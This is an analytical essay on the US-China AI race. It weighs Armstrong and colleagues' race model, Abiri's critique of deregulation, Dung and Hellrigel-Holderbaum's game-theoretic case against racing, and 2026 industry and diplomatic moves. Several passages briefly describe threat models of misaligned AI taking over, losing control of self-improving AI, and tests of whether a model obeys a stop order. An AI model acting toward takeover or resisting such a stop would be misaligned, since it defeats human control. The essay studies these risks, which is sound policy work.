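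Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving enmity, so the formula supports both Aschenbrenner and the critics of the race framing. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the runner-up's. If the United States leads, how safely it can develop AI depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. By this reasoning, an American speech about the evils of Chinese AI matters less than one that makes Chinese officials expect an American victory to bring down their government. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" could easily have that effect. Aschenbrenner's proposed promise to stay out of China's affairs would reduce Chinese enmity if Beijing believed it.

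A chip ban can also change both the American lead and China's enmity. Suppose it increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If China's enmity stays at 0.5, the level of safety the leader can maintain rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the ban raises China's enmity to 0.8, that level falls to about 0.38, slightly lower than before the ban. In this example, the ban helps only if China's enmity stays below 0.75. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity, so the formula can't show whether the actual controls have helped.

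High enmity can also be reasonable. A Uyghur exile has good reason to dread a Chinese victory, and softer rhetoric from Washington wouldn't change that. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" of AI to avoid falling behind. Accepting that risk would imply an enmity of at least 0.1. A voter could agree that the Chinese government is cruel and still think a one-in-ten chance of losing everything is too great a risk to take to beat it.

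### What rivals know about each other

The formula Δ/*e* applies when everyone's capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safer when teams know less about capabilities. Their formulas give the results below for two teams, if capabilities can vary by one and a half times what a team would gain from dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with enmity of 1 | Chance of disaster with enmity of 0.5 |
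|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25 per cent | None |
| Only its own capability | 50 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Everyone's capability | 52 per cent | 30 per cent |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. At an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public is safer than each team knowing only its own, so openness between rivals may help once they fear each other less.

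With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to between 70 and 75 per cent, whatever the teams know. But a national model that isn't trying to be first doesn't count as another team. Switzerland's Apertus, for example, gives OpenAI no reason to shorten its safety tests.

The model leaves out some dangers of secrecy. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and go to war. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to make an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have since studied the subject in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). *Against racing to AGI* cites them and Armstrong and colleagues for the assumption that racers give up some safety to gain an advantage.

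The model also has a single winner at a single moment, whereas companies release new systems every few months. In it, safety measures always slow development, although some precautions, such as protecting an AI model from theft, can preserve a lead. It also assumes that everyone understands the danger, but Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such policymakers would cut precautions even without enmity, and persuading them that the danger was real might do more for safety than changing how they talk about China.

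### If one side holds back

Supporters of an American lead reply that a careful country would lose to a careless one. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI could pose extremely grave threats to national security within two or three years. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him as arguing that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

The race model gives this reply some support, because it shows that mild restraint by one side can make everyone less safe. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. If a law forces it to choose 0.5, the runner-up overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to about 70 per cent.

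Stricter restraint has the opposite effect. If the law requires a safety level of 0.9, the runner-up can win with almost 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to about 30 per cent. The less careful team still wins, but it is more careful than either team would have been in an open race. However, the leading country values this outcome at 0.35 and racing at 0.4, so its government might well refuse. The calculation also assumes that the runner-up trusts the law to last and takes no more risk than it needs to win, whereas Amodei fears a rival that would be careless anyway.

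*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, criticizes the policy of giving up oversight to win the race, which it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It argues that the policy makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down a lot, and being first brings more security than hasty development destroys.

His best evidence is that the American lead has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap on the MMLU exam fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared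 with China's $9.3 billion.

The exam exaggerates how far China caught up, because scores near the top mark can't be far apart. But Anthropic itself estimated in 2026 that Chinese models were only months behind, which also suggests that leads are short. Short leads weaken the case for sacrificing safety to gain one. A short lead is also easier to lose through delay, since a country that is six months ahead can't spend a year on tests and stay in front. In the race model, a small Δ leads to low safety unless enmity is also low.

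Much therefore depends on Abiri's second point, that safety rules slow development only a little. He says companies find that well-designed rules can make development smoother, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. As he notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is encouraging, but a two-month delay matters much less to a carmaker than to an AI company with a six-month lead.

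How much a safety review slows a company depends on whether it can keep training models during the review. Suppose a company releases four models a year, each after a 30-day review. If it can train the next model during the review, every release comes 30 days later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't accumulate. If it has to stop training each time, it loses 120 days a year. Supporters of safety rules can fairly say that a review slows development little if training continues. A rule that stops training after a dangerous test result slows it more, though it may also prevent more harm.

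Abiri thinks China makes a similar sacrifice. Its 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence before any service was launched. The final version dropped the general licensing requirement and a strict rule on accuracy, but kept the requirement to uphold core socialist values. If fear of falling behind helped produce these changes, it weakened the rules Beijing cared less about and left its political controls in place.

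Abiri's third point is that going first without safeguards is dangerous. He expects cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If rivals copy a dangerous model within months, its country of origin has to defend itself against the same abilities. This is a good argument for testing models before release and protecting them from theft. It is a weaker argument for rules on subjects such as copyright, which companies also ask governments to relax because of China.

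### When is it rational to race?

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, examines whether racing serves a country's own interests. They define racing as making speed the main aim of AI policy. They begin with the view of supporters of racing, who treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. They then revise three of the payoffs.

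| What the countries do | Value to one of them according to supporters of racing | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

A race between the two countries would be less worthwhile because it would increase several risks at once. Misaligned AI might take over, someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened government could start a war to stop its rival. Solving the technical problem of alignment would prevent only the first of these. Racing would also undermine safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if nobody is willing to stop, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models.

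The value of racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain control over the loser. To gain that control, a country might need AI that is many generations ahead, and its rival could steal the model or sabotage a data centre. AI companies' security is generally thought to reach only the second or third of five levels, well short of what would stop a determined government.

The last change matters most. After the first two, racing is still never the worse choice. It does as well as holding back if the other country holds back, and better if the other country races. Racing becomes the worse choice against a country that holds back only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, to account for the benefits of joint safety research, shared rules and ways to check that both sides follow them. The contest then becomes a stag hunt, named after two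 hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each country does best by holding back if it expects the other to do the same.

With the revised numbers, holding back is the better choice if a country thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the options would keep the same order, but the chance would have to be more than two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order, so their argument can show that restraint may be rational, but not how much trust in the rival it requires.

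They decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. Their table favours racing in that case, 1 to 0, although they add that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. Their main reply is that no rival is certain to race and that a country can influence what its rival chooses. China's aims and the danger that talk of a race becomes self-fulfilling are therefore central to their case. They also consider deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. It might allow more time for safety work, but an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

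Rendall and colleagues returned to the subject in October 2026 and identified three dangers for the United States in racing: it could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or it and its rival could both lose control of AI. They doubt that either government would attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they think one might take that risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

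They object to Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. This doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that anyone who makes it should explain who will decide to slow down, and when.

### Rivalry between companies

The race model applies to teams, and an American AI company's nearest rival is often another American company. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese company with an enmity of 1. If the Chinese company were its only rival, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.3, but the American competitor limits it to 0.2. A chip ban that increased the lead over the Chinese company to 0.5 wouldn't make the leader any safer, because the American competitor would still limit it to 0.2.

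Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows how competition can weaken a safety promise. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the race model's terms, Anthropic replaced a fixed level of safety with one that depends on Δ.

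That is strong evidence that competition affects safety, but weaker evidence about competition between nations, since a competitor could be OpenAI as easily as DeepSeek. Anthropic can reasonably argue that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful companies. But if every company adopted the same condition and none had a significant lead, no company would have to pause.

A government can solve this problem within its own borders by applying the same rule to everyone. If Congress required a 30-day review, OpenAI and Anthropic would both wait, and neither would lose ground to the other. As Rendall and colleagues note, this is much harder between countries, which have no common government. The race framing can make the domestic problem look as hard as the international one, because any delay at home appears to help China. The US may lose some ground to China during a delay, but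 policymakers have to weigh that loss against the benefits of a common rule at home.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat.

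Anthropic could promise the first step by itself because evaluators needn't slow a company down much. But each company would lose by slowing down alone, so they would have to coordinate the pace. An agreement between competitors to delay their products could break competition law, so the companies would probably need the government's help.

By 14 September, President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". He had made the same argument in May, when he postponed his order on AI testing. Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it would leave time for safety, whereas Trump treated it as a reason not to slow down.

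The episode suggests that by September company rivalry was no longer the only obstacle. Two of the industry's most prominent leaders had agreed on a pledge, and the president cited the national lead when he rejected guardrails. He dislikes regulation in general, though, so the episode doesn't prove that the race framing caused his refusal.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump's refusal didn't prevent talks with China. About a week later, American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). After Trump met Xi that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The plans also included a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China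 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The direct channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident. Bessent also said neither country should have illusions about their differences and that they would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

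The race framing may nevertheless limit what the two sides can agree on. None of the aims Bessent listed would slow either country's development or restrict what it may build.

Even so, the aims are more specific than those of some earlier agreements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* observes that the only binding commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both joined in 2023, was to meet again. An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Exchanging test methods could make both countries' models safer without giving either an advantage, because neither gains if the other loses control of its AI.

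During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to AI alignment in the same way. Test methods are harder to share safely, because a detailed test of a model's hacking abilities may also show how to improve them. American and Chinese officials could start with tests of whether a model obeys an order to stop, which reveal much less about how to build a better weapon.
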